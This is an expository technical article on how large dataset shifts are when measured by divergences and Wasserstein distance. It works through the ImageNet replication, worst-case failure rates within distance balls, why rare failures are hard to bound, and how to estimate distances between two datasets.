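# How large real dataset shifts are when measured in divergence and transport distance

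## What does it mean to measure a dataset shift?

Dataset shift is a difference between the data used to test a predictive model and the data the model receives afterwards. Statisticians treat both as samples from probability distributions, so the size of a shift is a distance between two distributions, which can be defined in several ways. The size matters because some guarantees about a model cover every distribution within a stated distance of the test data but none beyond it.

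ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs long used to compare image classifiers, is a well-studied case. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built a second test set of 10,000 images by following the original procedure. They took photographs uploaded in a similar period to Flickr, the photo-sharing site the original images came from, and gave paid online workers the original labelling instructions. They then tested existing classifiers on the new images. ResNet-152, a widely used neural network, labelled 78.3% of the old test images correctly and 67.0% of the new ones. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%.

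Chance cannot explain drops of this size, because with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval extends at most about one percentage point to either side. Over-tuning also looks unlikely. Researchers had adjusted their models against the old test set for years, which could inflate scores on it, but then the later, more heavily tuned models should have lost the most, and they tended to lose slightly less. Recht and colleagues concluded that the two test sets differ mainly in distribution, despite the matching recipe. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) later found a statistical bias in how the replication controlled for selection frequency, a measure of image quality based on human annotations. Correcting for this bias left 3.6 (± 1.5) points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained. The correction changes the explanation of the shift,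 but the models still score lower on the new images.

### The guarantee and its radius

Write P for the source distribution, the one behind the original test set, and Q for the target distribution, the one behind the data that come later. Both are distributions over pairs of an input X (a photograph) and a label Y. The failure event is the set of pairs on which the model gives the wrong answer, and its probability under P is the failure rate p. A guarantee under shift then has this form:

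For every Q within distance r of P, the probability of failure under Q is at most q.

*Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions* (Weber, Li and colleagues, 2022) states its certificates this way, for any bounded loss as well as for plain errors. The set of all distributions within r of P is called the ball, and r is its radius. The worst-case rate is the highest failure probability under any distribution in the ball, and q must be at least that high. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024) calls the ball an "ambiguity set". Distributionally robust optimization looks for decisions that do best under the worst distribution in such a set.

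At radius zero the ball contains only P, and the guarantee is the same as the test result. As the radius grows, the worst-case rate can only rise or stay level, and at some point the bound becomes vacuous: it rules out nothing of interest, as when the error rate is bounded by 100%. A bound well below 100% can also be vacuous. For example, a 10% limit is informative for mislabelled holiday photographs but worthless for an accident that people will tolerate once in a million uses.

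### Six distances on one small example

Suppose every photograph is easy, ordinary or hard, with shares of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 under P and 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4 under Q. A classifier fails on all the hard photographs and no others, so its failure rate rises from 20% to 40%. In the last row of the table, easy photographs are at position 0 on a line, ordinary ones at 1 and hard ones at 2. The sums are over the three kinds of photograph, z. For continuous data, integrals replace the sums and the density ratio dQ/dP replaces Q(z)/P(z).

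| Distance | Formula | Range | Value here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation, TV | Σ max(Q(z) − P(z), 0) | 0 to 1 | 0 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.2 |
| KL divergence, KL(Q‖P) | Σ Q(z) ln(Q(z)/P(z)) | 0 to ∞ | 0.3 ln 0.6 + 0 + 0.4 ln 2 = 0.124 nats |
| Chi-squared divergence, χ²(Q‖P) | Σ (Q(z) − P(z))² / P(z) | 0 to ∞ | 0.04/0.5 + 0 + 0.04/0.2 = 0.28 |
| Hellinger distance, H | √(½ Σ (√Q(z) − √P(z))²) | 0 to 1 | √(½ (0.0254 + 0 + 0.0343)) = 0.173 |
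| Density-ratio bound, Γ | largest Q(z)/P(z) | 1 to ∞ | largest of 0.6, 1 and 2 = 2 |
| Wasserstein distance, W₁ | least average distance that probability mass must travel to turn P into Q | 0 to the greatest distance between two inputs | 0.2 of the mass moves 2 steps = 0.4 |

Total variation is the largest difference in probability that P and Q give to any event. In the example, that event is "the photograph is hard", which is also the failure event. KL is the average under Q of the logarithm of the density ratio dQ/dP, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural. Chi-squared is the average under P of (dQ/dP − 1) squared. This is equivalent to dividing each squared change in probability by P(z), so a change in a rare outcome counts more than an equal change in a common one. In the example, a change of 0.2 adds 0.08 for the easy photographs and 0.2 for the hard ones. Γ depends only on the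 worst density ratio.

Readers need to check conventions before comparing published values. KL and chi-squared depend on the order of their arguments. Swapping P and Q in the example changes KL from 0.124 to 0.117 and chi-squared from 0.28 to 0.233. Kuhn and colleagues define a separately named ball for each order. The Hellinger distance is defined with or without a factor of one half. *An Introductory Guide to Fano's Inequality with Applications in Statistical Estimation* (2019) leaves it out, which would change 0.173 to 0.244. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) likewise gives a maximum of 2, compared with 1 under the table's convention. Wasserstein distances depend on an exponent, which is 1 in the table. Using exponent 2 means averaging squared distances and then taking the square root, which gives 0.63 in the example.

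A limit on one of these distances can also limit others. The same introductory guide gives the inequalities 2·TV² ≤ KL ≤ ln(1 + χ²). The average of the squared density ratio under P equals the average of the ratio under Q, which cannot exceed Γ, so χ² ≤ Γ − 1 and therefore ln(1 + χ²) ≤ ln Γ. In the example, the four quantities are 0.08 ≤ 0.124 ≤ 0.247 ≤ 0.693, where the last is ln 2. Limiting Γ is a strong assumption because it also limits chi-squared, KL and total variation, whereas limiting total variation does not limit any of the other three.

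### When the target contains something new

Suppose 1% of the target photographs are of a fourth kind that never occurs under P, and the other three shares shrink in proportion. Total variation rises from 0.2 to 0.206 and the Hellinger distance from 0.173 to 0.186, while KL, chi-squared and Γ all become infinite. As Kuhn and colleagues explain, KL and chi-squared are finite only if Q gives no probability to anything that has probability zero under P. The support of a distribution is, roughly, the set of outcomes that can occur under it. When the supports of P and Q do not overlap, total variation and Hellinger also reach their maximum of 1, and all five values are the same whether the supports are close together or far apart.

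This problem is common with real data. Two collections of photographs rarely share an image, so comparing the raw files directly puts the collections as far apart as possible. Weber and colleagues encounter the problem when they consider a ball around a finite sample, because every continuous distribution is at Hellinger distance 1 from the sample, even the one that produced it. Anyone who estimates a divergence has to get around this, usually by grouping inputs or modelling the density ratio.

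Wasserstein distance avoids this problem. Kuhn and colleagues picture two piles of sand and the least work needed to shovel one into the shape of the other. Sand can move to a place that had none, so the distance stays finite as long as the places are finitely far apart. Adding the fourth kind at position 3 on the line raises W₁ from 0.4 to 0.419. *Contextual Optimization under Covariate Shift* (2024) uses Wasserstein balls partly for this reason. Its method needs distributions that lie in two balls at once, and balls defined by standard divergences may not overlap when their centres have different supports.

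To use a Wasserstein distance, somebody has to choose how far apart two inputs are. Moving the hard photographs from position 2 to position 10 raises W₁ from 0.4 to 2, although no probability has changed. In *A Simple Measure of Robustness for External Validity under Covariate Shifts*, Spini (2021) prefers KL because taking the logarithm of income, a routine step in applied economics, changes a Wasserstein distance but leaves every divergence in the KL family unchanged. A Wasserstein radius is therefore meaningless without its metric, and two radii with different metrics (such as distance between pixels and distance between a network's internal features) are not comparable.

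A small Wasserstein distance also need not keep failures rare. If the hard photographs are only 0.01 away from the easy ones, W₁ falls to 0.002, but the failure rate still doubles. Guarantees over Wasserstein balls typically also assume that the model's loss changes smoothly with the input, which Weber and colleagues describe as hard to verify for large neural networks.

### Which part of the distribution moved

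P and Q are distributions over pairs (X, Y), and a shift can change different parts of that distribution. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the probability of each label given the input stays the same. In label shift, the label frequencies change but the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. In conditional shift, the probabilities of the labels given the input change. For a model that predicts a disease from a patient's record, an older group of patients would be a covariate shift, an epidemic a label shift, and a new diagnostic standard a conditional shift. Real shifts often mix these types. Recht and colleagues matched the class distribution when they rebuilt the ImageNet test set, so label shift is an unlikely source of the drop in accuracy.

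The distinction affects what a measurement can catch. For KL an exact identity holds:

For two joint distributions P and Q of X and Y, KL(Q‖P) equals the KL divergence between their distributions of X plus the average, under Q, of the KL divergence between their distributions of Y given X.

Spini uses this identity to separate personal characteristics that a census records from those it does not. The second term is never negative, so comparing inputs alone gives a lower bound on the whole shift, and the two are equal only if the relation of Y to X has not changed. Pure label shift is much easier to measure, because the whole distance equals the distance between the label frequencies. If a disease goes from 10% to 20% of patients, and sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, the KL divergence is 0.044 nats, however complicated the records are.

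Shifts can be natural or constructed. Natural shifts arise when real data is collected or used, as with the second ImageNet test set or a hospital model used at another hospital. Experimenters construct shifts by blurring images, adding noise or removing part of a class. Constructed shifts are convenient because the experimenter controls their size, but that size is not evidence of how large a shift to expect in practice.

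### What a change in failure rate implies

Full distributions over photographs or medical records are hard to compare, and failure rates are easy to compare. The data-processing inequality links the two. In the words of Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, transforming the data "can only reduce the ability to distinguish between two probability distributions". As a formula, for any summary T of the data,

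D(Q_T‖P_T) ≤ D(Q‖P),

where P_T and Q_T are the distributions of the summary. The inequality holds for total variation, KL, chi-squared and Hellinger, and Γ behaves the same way. If T records only "failed" or "did not fail", the left side compares two coin flips, one with the failure rate under P and the other with the failure rate under Q.

In the example those rates are 0.2 and 0.4. The KL divergence between the two coins is 0.4 ln(0.4/0.2) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.8) = 0.105, compared with 0.124 for the full distributions. Chi-squared falls from 0.28 to 0.25 and Hellinger from 0.173 to 0.156. All three are smaller because merging easy and ordinary photographs into one outcome hides the change in their relative proportions. Total variation and Γ stay at 0.2 and 2 because the failure event happens to be the one on which P and Q differ most.

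By the inequality, the total variation distance between two distributions is at least the observed change in failure rate. This minimum is the smallest consistent radius. ResNet-152 failed on 21.7% of the old ImageNet test images and 33.0% of the new ones, so, ignoring sampling error and over-tuning, the total variation distance between the two distributions is at least 0.113. It could be far larger, since two sets of photographs can differ in many ways that don't affect one network's errors. The change in failure rate is not a lower bound on Wasserstein distance. In the case above where hard and easy photographs lay 0.01 apart, the failure rate changed by 0.2 but W₁ was 0.002.

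### Why the radius needs evidence

Under a guarantee over a ball, failure stays below q if Q lies in the ball. Only data on actual shifts can show whether Q lies there.

Spini's analysis of the Oregon Health Insurance Experiment is an example of such an answer. In 2008 Oregon held a lottery for the option to enrol in public health insurance, and winners were 5.8 percentage points less likely to have out-of-pocket medical expenses. Assuming pure covariate shift, Spini found that the smallest KL shift in six personal characteristics that would bring this effect to zero is 0.327 nats. To interpret this number, he measured how far the eligible population of each US state lies from the participants in the experiment, using the five characteristics that census data record. The distances run from 0.127 for Oregon itself to 1.61 for Vermont, and twenty-four states fall below 0.327. That count is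 optimistic because it leaves out the sixth characteristic, smoking, which stands in for health. If smoking adds as much distance as the other five together, only Oregon, Colorado and Washington remain. Allowing for sampling error also leaves only those three, since the lower end of a one-sided 95% interval for the 0.327 is about 0.16. For the lottery's effect on prescriptions the critical shift is only 0.054, less than the distance to any state, so that finding is not guaranteed to hold in any of them, although it may well hold in many.

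A radius chosen for convenience may be smaller than the shifts that occur, in which case the guarantee is true but does not apply to them. A radius large enough to cover them may make the bound vacuous. The ImageNet replication implies a total variation radius of 0.113 for ResNet-152. Total variation limits how much the probability of any event can change, so within that radius an error rate of 21.7% could rise to 33.0%, which is still a usable bound. But a failure that occurs once in 100,000 cases under P could occur in more than 11% of cases.

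## How far can a failure rate rise within a given radius?

Suppose a model fails with probability p on the source distribution, and the target can be any distribution within radius r of it. For total variation, KL, chi-squared, Hellinger distance and the density-ratio bound, the worst-case failure rate q is an exact function of p and r alone. For Wasserstein distance, q also depends on how close the harmless inputs lie to the ones that cause failures.

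### From two distributions to two coins

Half of the argument is the data-processing inequality. If Q lies within r of P, then the Bernoulli distribution with Q's failure probability q also lies within r of the one with P's failure probability p. So q cannot exceed the largest value that keeps the first distribution within r of the second.

The other half shows that some distribution in the ball reaches this value. Multiplying the probability of every failing case by q/p, and of every other case by (1 − q)/(1 − p), turns P into a distribution with failure rate q. Its density ratio to P takes only two values, so its distance from P equals the distance between the coins. In the photograph example, the classifier fails on the hard photographs, which make up 20% of the total. Doubling their weight and scaling the rest by 0.75 gives shares of 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4. The failure rate is then 40%,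 and the chi-squared divergence is 0.25, which matches the two coins and is the smallest possible at that failure rate.

In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) apply the same reduction to prediction sets, which are sets of labels meant to contain the true label with a stated probability. They show that a set keeps its stated probability under every shift in a divergence ball if it is built for a higher probability, and that this higher value is the same for every source distribution.

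### The worst case for each distance

For total variation the two coins differ by q − p, so q = p + r.

For chi-squared, the divergence between the coins is (q − p)²/(p(1 − p)). Setting this equal to r and solving gives q = p + √(r·p(1 − p)). Cauchois and colleagues have 2r in place of r because they define chi-squared with a factor of one half.

For KL, q solves

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)) = r.

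The left side is zero at q = p and grows in both directions, so there can be two roots. The smaller root is the lowest failure rate in the ball and the larger one is the highest. There is no closed formula for the roots, but a few steps of bisection find either one.

If p = sin²θ and q = sin²ψ, the squared Hellinger distance between the coins, 1 − √(pq) − √((1 − p)(1 − q)), equals 1 − cos(ψ − θ). Within radius r, the angle can therefore grow by at most φ, where cos φ = 1 − r², so the worst-case failure rate is sin²(θ + φ). Weber and colleagues state their certificate in terms of the mean and variance of a general bounded loss, and for plain errors it reduces to this expression. Their theorem also requires r² to be at most 1 − √p. At the largest radius this allows, θ + φ reaches 90 degrees and the worst-case rate is 100%.

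For the density-ratio bound, no event can become more than Γ times likelier, so q = Γp.

All these formulas are capped at 100%. The table gives their values for an ordinary error rate of 5% and for a one-in-a-million failure. The last row relates to the argument about transport below.

| Distance | Worst-case rate q | Radius | q for p = 0.05 | q for p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | p + r | 0.01 | 0.060 | 0.010 |
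| Chi-squared | p + √(r·p(1 − p)) | 0.01 | 0.072 | 0.0001 |
| KL | larger root of the equation above | 0.01 | 0.084 | 0.0016 |
| KL | same | 1 | 0.556 | 0.095 |
| Hellinger | sin²(θ + φ) | 0.1 | 0.129 | 0.020 |
| Density ratio | Γp | Γ = 2 | 0.100 | 0.000002 |
| Wasserstein, every safe input at least d from failure | at most p + r/d | 0.01·d | 0.060 | 0.010 |

A radius of 0.01 means something different in each row, so the useful comparison is between the last two columns.

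Simpler bounds on q are common, and for rare failures they can be much too high. Gerchinovitz and colleagues list several, including q ≤ p + √(r/ln(1/p)) for KL, which is valid for small p. For the one-in-a-million failure at radius 0.01, this bound gives 0.027, while the exact value is 0.0016. Going through total variation, with the inequality 2·TV² ≤ KL, gives 0.071. For Hellinger distance, a classical bound due to Le Cam gives 0.14, while the exact value is 0.020. A certificate built on one of these bounds can look vacuous when the exact one is not, although at one in a million even the exact values are high.

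### The transport budget

Wasserstein distance measures how much probability moves and how far. If every safe input lies at least d from the failure region, then moving a share m of the probability from safe inputs into that region adds at least m·d to the distance. Within radius r, m is therefore at most r/d, so a failure rate that starts at p can rise to at most p + r/d.

Blanchet and Murthy (2016), in *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport*, derive the exact worst case. The failure rate rises most when the safe inputs closest to the failure region move just inside it. The worst-case rate therefore equals the source probability of the failure region and everything within some distance u of it, where the radius determines u. Chen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2018) give the procedure for a finite test set in *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls*. It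 sorts the safe inputs by their distance to failure and moves them in that order until the total distance moved reaches the radius times the number of inputs. Suppose 5 of 100 test inputs fail and the five nearest safe ones lie at distances 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5. A radius of 0.01 allows a total distance of 1, which is enough to move four of them, so the failure rate rises from 5% to 9%. A radius of 0.012 also allows 40% of the fifth input's weight to move, which raises the rate to 9.4%.

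The bound p + r/d is useless when some safe inputs lie right at the edge of the failure region, because d is then zero, but the exact worst case can still be informative. Suppose inputs spread evenly over a line from 0 to 1, and the model fails on the last stretch, of length p. Moving all inputs within u of that stretch to its edge uses u²/2 of transport distance, so a radius of r allows u = √(2r). With r = 0.01 the failure rate rises by 0.14, to 0.19 for p = 0.05 and to 0.14 for the one-in-a-million failure. A gap between safe and failing inputs helps a great deal but is hard to count on. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (Campi, Carè and colleagues, 2025) notes that even state-of-the-art neural networks can misread inputs after slight perturbations, so some correctly handled inputs lie very close to failing ones. The metric also has to assign a distance to changing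 a label, since a correctly classified photograph becomes an error as soon as its label changes.

A compromise is to choose some distance d and measure how often an input lies within d of a failure. Probability that ends up in the failure region under Q either started within d of it or travelled at least d, and the budget limits the travelling part to r/d. Hence

q ≤ P(input lies within d of a failure) + r/d, for every d.

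Campi and colleagues estimate the first term, which they call adversarial risk, from the training data without a separate test set. *Data-driven Reachable Set Estimation with Tunable Adversarial and Wasserstein Distributional Guarantees* (2026) gives this kind of guarantee for predicted trajectories, with an added term that depends on the ratio of the Wasserstein radius to the perturbation radius. In the line example, the best choice is d = 0.1, which gives a bound of 0.25 for p = 0.05, compared with an exact worst case of 0.19.

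Total variation is the special case of transport distance in which any two different inputs are a distance of 1 apart. Then d equals 1 and the worst-case failure rate is p + r.

### Why rare failures suffer most

The one-in-a-million failure is 50,000 times rarer than the 5% error, but its worst-case rate is 50,000 times lower only under the density-ratio bound. At the other radii in the table, its worst-case rate is about 700 times lower than that of the 5% error for chi-squared, 50 times lower for KL at 0.01, and roughly 6 times lower for total variation, for Hellinger distance and for KL at 1.

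The reason is how each distance measures a change in the probability of a very unlikely event. Total variation depends only on the amount of probability moved, so raising the failure rate by 0.01 gives a distance of 0.01 whether the rate started at 5% or at one in a million. Hellinger distance is nearly as insensitive to the starting rate p. As p falls towards zero, the worst-case failure rate at radius 0.1 approaches r²(2 − r²) = 0.0199, not zero.

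For a small failure rate p, the chi-squared divergence is approximately the squared change in the rate divided by p. Raising the rate from one in a million to one in ten thousand gives a divergence of about (0.0001)²/0.000001 = 0.01, so this hundredfold increase just fits within a radius of 0.01. The worst-case rate within radius r is close to p + √(r·p), so a failure that is 100 times rarer has a worst-case rate only about 10 times lower.

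KL divergence averages the logarithm of the density ratio under the new distribution, and the logarithm grows very slowly. Raising the failure rate from one in a million to 0.0016 multiplies it by about 1,600. The logarithm of 1,600 is 7.4, which contributes 0.012 when weighted by the new rate of 0.0016. The other cases become slightly less likely, which subtracts 0.0016 and leaves a divergence of about 0.010. A radius of 1 lets the rate rise to 0.095, because 0.095 times the logarithm of 95,000 (11.5) is 1.09, and the other cases subtract 0.09. Starting from a much rarer failure lowers these limits only slowly. If the original rate is one in a hundred million, the worst case for radius 0.01 is 0.00096, still more than half of 0.0016. With a radius of 1, the original rate would have to be about 10⁻⁴⁶ for the worst case to fall to 1%.

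The order of the arguments matters here too. If the radius of 0.01 limits KL(P‖Q) instead of KL(Q‖P), a one-in-a-million failure rate can rise to 0.010, about six times the value in the table. The order makes little difference for a 5% error rate, which can rise to 0.087 under KL(P‖Q) and 0.084 under KL(Q‖P).

Birrell, Dupuis and colleagues (2019), in *Distributional Robustness and Uncertainty Quantification for Rare Events*, explain the pattern in general terms. KL limits only the average of the logarithm of the density ratio, and the probability of a rare event depends on how large the ratio gets in the tail, so bounding it requires control of all the moments. They work with the Rényi divergences, a family with a parameter α that gives more weight to large density ratios as α grows. In the usual normalisation, which differs from theirs by a factor of α, the divergence D_α is KL at α = 1,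 ln(1 + χ²) at α = 2 and ln Γ at α = ∞. Applied to a single event, their inequality becomes

q ≤ (p·e^D)^((α − 1)/α), where D is the limit on D_α.

The exponent determines how quickly the bound falls as the original failure probability falls. It is 0 for KL, so this inequality gives no useful bound there, and only the logarithmic dependence on the failure probability remains. It is one half for chi-squared and 1 for the density-ratio bound. With a divergence limit of D = 1 and an original failure probability of one in a million, the bound is 0.0016 at α = 2, 0.00001 at α = 10 and 0.0000027 at α = ∞, compared with 0.095 for a KL radius of 1.

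A limit on Γ, or at least on a divergence with high α, seems the better choice when failures are rare, though it may not hold. Birrell and colleagues call a density-ratio bound untenable in many cases, because the tail of Q must then shrink at least as fast as the tail of P. One of their applications uses 124 recorded failure times of lithium-ion batteries. In the model they fit, the probability of very early failure falls off as a power of time as time approaches zero. They would like to test the model against alternatives that fall off more slowly, but the density ratio of any such alternative grows without limit towards time zero, so no finite Γ includes it. Data are also scarcest in the tail, so a dataset that looks consistent with Γ = 2 is weak evidence that the bound holds there.

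### How rare must a failure be on the source data?

Inverting the formulas gives the failure rate that the model must achieve on source data to keep its worst-case rate tolerable. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) tabulates this stricter rate for several divergences, with closed formulas for chi-squared and total variation and a one-dimensional search for KL. Its variation distance is twice the total variation used here. Chen and colleagues credit the KL result to Hu and Hong. *On the risk levels of distributionally robust chance constrained problems* (2024) calls a risk level rescaled to allow for uncertainty about the distribution a "perturbed risk level".

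At ordinary error rates, the required safety margin is moderate. To keep its error rate below 5% on every distribution within the radius, a model needs a source error rate of 4% for a total variation radius of 0.01, 3.2% for a chi-squared radius of 0.01, 2.5% for a KL radius of 0.01 and 0.7% for a Hellinger radius of 0.1.

If the tolerable failure rate is one in a million, no source rate is low enough with a total variation radius of 0.01 or a Hellinger radius of 0.1. A model that never fails on P could still fail in 1% or 2% of cases, respectively, under some Q in the ball. With a KL radius of 0.01, a low enough source rate exists in principle, but it is around 10⁻⁴³⁴⁹. The source rate must be at most one in ten billion with a chi-squared radius of 0.01, and one in two million with Γ = 2.

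The size of the test set also limits how low a failure rate p we can establish. If a model has no failures in n independent test cases, the 95% upper confidence limit on p is about 3/n. Showing that p is at most one in ten billion would therefore take about thirty billion test cases without a failure. With a more realistic 10,000 failure-free cases, p could still be as high as 0.0003, and a shift within a chi-squared radius of 0.01 could raise that to 0.002.

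### The tolerable radii

The next table gives the radii at which the worst-case rate reaches ten times p and one half. For p = 0.05 the two radii are equal.

| Distance | p = 0.05: q reaches 0.5 (ten times p) | p = 0.000001: q reaches ten times p | p = 0.000001: q reaches 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.45 | 0.000009 | 0.50 |
| Chi-squared | 4.3 | 0.000081 | 250,000 |
| KL | 0.83 | 0.000014 | 6.2 |
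| Hellinger | 0.39 | 0.0015 | 0.54 |
| Density ratio Γ | 10 | 10 | 500,000 |
| Wasserstein, every safe input exactly d from failure | 0.45·d | 0.000009·d | 0.50·d |

For a 5% error rate, even a total variation radius of 0.2 gives a worst case of 25%, which is poor but still informative. For the one-in-a-million failure, the middle column, which gives the radii for a tenfold rise, is more relevant than the last, because anyone who cares about such a failure would act long before the rate reached one half. Apart from Γ, the radii in the middle column are tiny. In the example of the line, where safe inputs go right up to the edge of the failure region, the Wasserstein radius is only 4 × 10⁻¹¹ of the line's length. The radii in the last column are much larger, since raising the rate to one half takes a KL divergence of 6.2 or a chi-squared divergence of 250,000.

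If a disease goes from 10% to 20% of patients while sick and healthy patients each look the same as before, no event becomes more than twice as likely, so a one-in-a-million failure can become at most a two-in-a-million failure. Yet this mild shift has a total variation distance of 0.1, a chi-squared divergence of 0.11, a KL divergence of 0.044 and a Hellinger distance of 0.10. Each is between about 70 and 11,000 times the radius that allows a tenfold rise in the failure rate. A ball just large enough to contain the shift allows the failure rate to reach 10% for total variation, 2% for Hellinger distance, 0.6% for KL and 0.03% for chi-squared. With Γ = 2, the bound is two in a million, the true maximum for this shift.

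## How is the distance between two datasets estimated?

The formulas for the worst-case failure rate assume a known radius. In practice, people have two finite datasets, one from P and one from Q, and must estimate how far apart the distributions are. A lower bound on that distance can show that Q lies outside the ball, where the guarantee does not apply, but only an upper bound can show that Q lies inside it. Samples readily give lower bounds on a divergence, but they give upper bounds only under strong assumptions, if at all.

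### Counting

For a variable with few possible values, such as a label, the simplest method is to count how often each value occurs in each dataset and put the shares into the formulas. The result is biased upwards, because chance makes the shares differ even when both samples come from the same distribution. Suppose P and Q are identical, with K equally common values, and each dataset has n cases. The estimated total variation distance is then about √(K/(πn)) on average. With 10,000 cases per dataset, this is 0.018 for ten values and 0.18 for a thousand. Real data can easily have a thousand values, since ten yes-or-no questions already have 1,024 possible combinations of answers. The estimates of KL, chi-squared and Γ are also infinite if any value occurs in the target sample but not in the source sample.

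Hore and Barber (2026), in *Distribution-free certificate of similarity between distributions with blurred total variation distance*, cite results showing that a consistent estimate of total variation requires many more than K/ln K cases, and that just distinguishing a distance of zero from some fixed positive distance requires on the order of K^(2/3).

Continuous variables have no fixed list of values to count, but their values can be grouped into bins. Merging outcomes can only bring two distributions closer together. Binning therefore lowers the estimate while sampling noise raises it, so the net error can be positive or negative.

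### Training a classifier to tell the datasets apart

Photographs and patient records have far too many possible values to count. The usual alternative is to pool the two datasets, mark each item as source or target, and train a classifier on part of the pool to predict the mark. On the remaining items, measure the share of source items that it assigns to the source and the share of target items that it assigns to the target. The average of the two shares is the balanced accuracy a, and

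TV ≥ 2a − 1.

To see why, let A be the set of inputs that the classifier assigns to the target. It correctly classifies a share Q(A) of target items and 1 − P(A) of source items. These shares add up to 1 + Q(A) − P(A), and Q(A) − P(A) cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV). Lecture notes from Carnegie Mellon University show that the best possible classifier reaches this bound, with an average error rate of ½(1 − TV). *Discriminative Estimation of Total Variation Distance* (2024) points out that for any other classifier, the true distance exceeds 2a − 1 by twice the gap between its error rate and the best possible one. If the best classifier would reach 95% accuracy and ours reaches 90%, the estimate is 0.8 instead of 0.9. The proxy A-distance, common in research on adapting models to new data, is 2(2a − 1), the same quantity on a scale from 0 to 2.

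The test items must not overlap with the training items. A flexible classifier can memorise which dataset each training item came from, so testing it on those items would put *a* close to 1 for any two datasets.

Michel and Näf (2020), in *High Probability Lower Bounds for the Total Variation Distance*, turn this into a lower bound with a stated confidence level. If a₀ and a₁ are the two shares, measured on m source and n target items, the bound at 95% confidence is a₀ + a₁ − 1 − 1.645√(a₀(1 − a₀)/m + a₁(1 − a₁)/n). They prefer such a bound to a significance test because two real samples hardly ever come from exactly the same distribution, so with enough data a good test will reject equality however small the difference is.

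The method can overlook a small shift. Michel and Näf simulate a source distribution that is normal in 12 dimensions and a target that is the same, except that 1% of its probability sits in a cluster some distance away. The total variation distance is just under 0.01, which is large enough to matter for rare failures. With 10,000 items from each, a random forest (a classifier made of many decision trees) did slightly worse than chance when the cutoff for assigning an item to the target was an estimated probability of 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.7, it assigned 75 target items and only 13 source items to the target, a difference that chance is unlikely to explain. Michel and Näf therefore offer a second estimator that chooses the cutoff from the data and corrects for that choice.

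### An example with 90% accuracy

Suppose a classifier correctly identifies the origin of 90% of the source items and 90% of the target items. Then the total variation distance is at least 0.8, and the proxy A-distance is 1.6. With 1,000 test items from each dataset, the correction for sampling error is 0.022, so the 95% lower bound on the total variation distance is 0.778. With 100 items from each, the bound is 0.73.

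These numbers must be computed from balanced accuracy. If nine tenths of the pooled items come from the source, a classifier that always answers "source" is right 90% of the time, but its balanced accuracy is 50%, which gives a lower bound of zero on the distance.

The two error rates also give lower bounds on the other divergences. The classifier's answer is computed from the data, so by the data-processing inequality P and Q are at least as far apart as two coins that land on "target" with probabilities 0.1 and 0.9. *Bounding Neyman-Pearson Region with f-Divergences* (2025) gives this bound for KL and notes that it is tighter than the one obtained through total variation. Here the two bounds are 1.76 and 1.28 nats. The table compares the lower bounds with the true values for two normal distributions with equal spread whose means lie 2.56 standard deviations apart, for which the best classifier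 is right 90% of the time. The last column shows how high a 5% error rate could rise if the radius were only the lower bound.

| Distance | Least value consistent with the classifier | Value for the two normal distributions | Worst case for a 5% error rate at the least value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | 0.80 | 0.80 | 85% |
| KL | 1.76 | 3.28 | 76% |
| Chi-squared | 7.1 | 712 | 63% |
| Hellinger | 0.63 | 0.75 | 84% |
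| Density ratio Γ | 9 | infinite | 45% |

The true chi-squared divergence is a hundred times its lower bound. If a new kind of item made up a thousandth of the target, both chi-squared and KL would be infinite, but the best classifier's accuracy would change by at most 0.05 percentage points. So an accuracy of 90% shows that the radius must be large, but not how large.

The last column does not predict how any particular model's errors will change, because the classifier may have relied on something that doesn't affect them, such as file format.

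### Density ratios and variational bounds

Most classifiers also output a probability ρ that an item comes from the target. If the pool contains equal numbers from both datasets, ρ/(1 − ρ) estimates the density ratio dQ/dP. The average logarithm of this ratio over target items estimates KL(Q‖P), and the largest ratio estimates Γ. Both estimates can be too high or too low, because the ratio is least reliable where source items are scarce, which is also where KL and Γ are most sensitive to it.

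Variational methods give a lower bound instead. The Donsker–Varadhan formula holds for any bounded function f of the data:

KL(Q‖P) ≥ (average of f under Q) − ln(average of e^f under P).

In the earlier example of easy, ordinary and hard photographs, setting f to 1 for hard photographs and 0 for the others gives a lower bound of 0.105. Setting f to the logarithm of the density ratio gives the exact value of 0.124. For real data, researchers use a neural network as f and train it to make the right-hand side as large as possible. Other divergences have similar formulas.

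The average of e^f under P is hard to estimate because a few very rare source cases with large values of f can dominate it, and a finite sample will usually miss them. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, show that this limit applies to every method that makes no assumptions about the distributions. In the notation used here, their theorem assumes that Q is known exactly and that N samples from P are available. If a method's lower bound on KL(Q‖P) is valid with probability 1 − δ for all distributions, it stays below ln N with probability at least 1 − 4δ. For 10,000 samples, ln N is 9.2 nats.

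The proof uses a distribution P′ that draws from Q with probability 1/N and from P otherwise. The density ratio of Q to P′ is at most N, so KL(Q‖P′) is at most ln N. But N samples from P′ have at least a one-in-four chance of containing nothing from Q, in which case they are indistinguishable from samples from P. A method that reported a divergence above ln N for P would therefore do so too often for P′, where that is false. *Wasserstein Dependency Measure for Representation Learning* (2019) gives a version of the proof for samples from both distributions, with the same limit. McAllester and Stratos also found an error in the published proof that MINE, a popular neural estimator, needs far fewer samples.

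This ln N ceiling seems a minor problem for failure bounds. A KL radius of 6.2 lets a one-in-a-million failure rate rise to one half, and ln N passes 6.2 at about 500 samples. In principle, then, a modest amount of data can give a lower bound large enough to show that a guarantee is useless.

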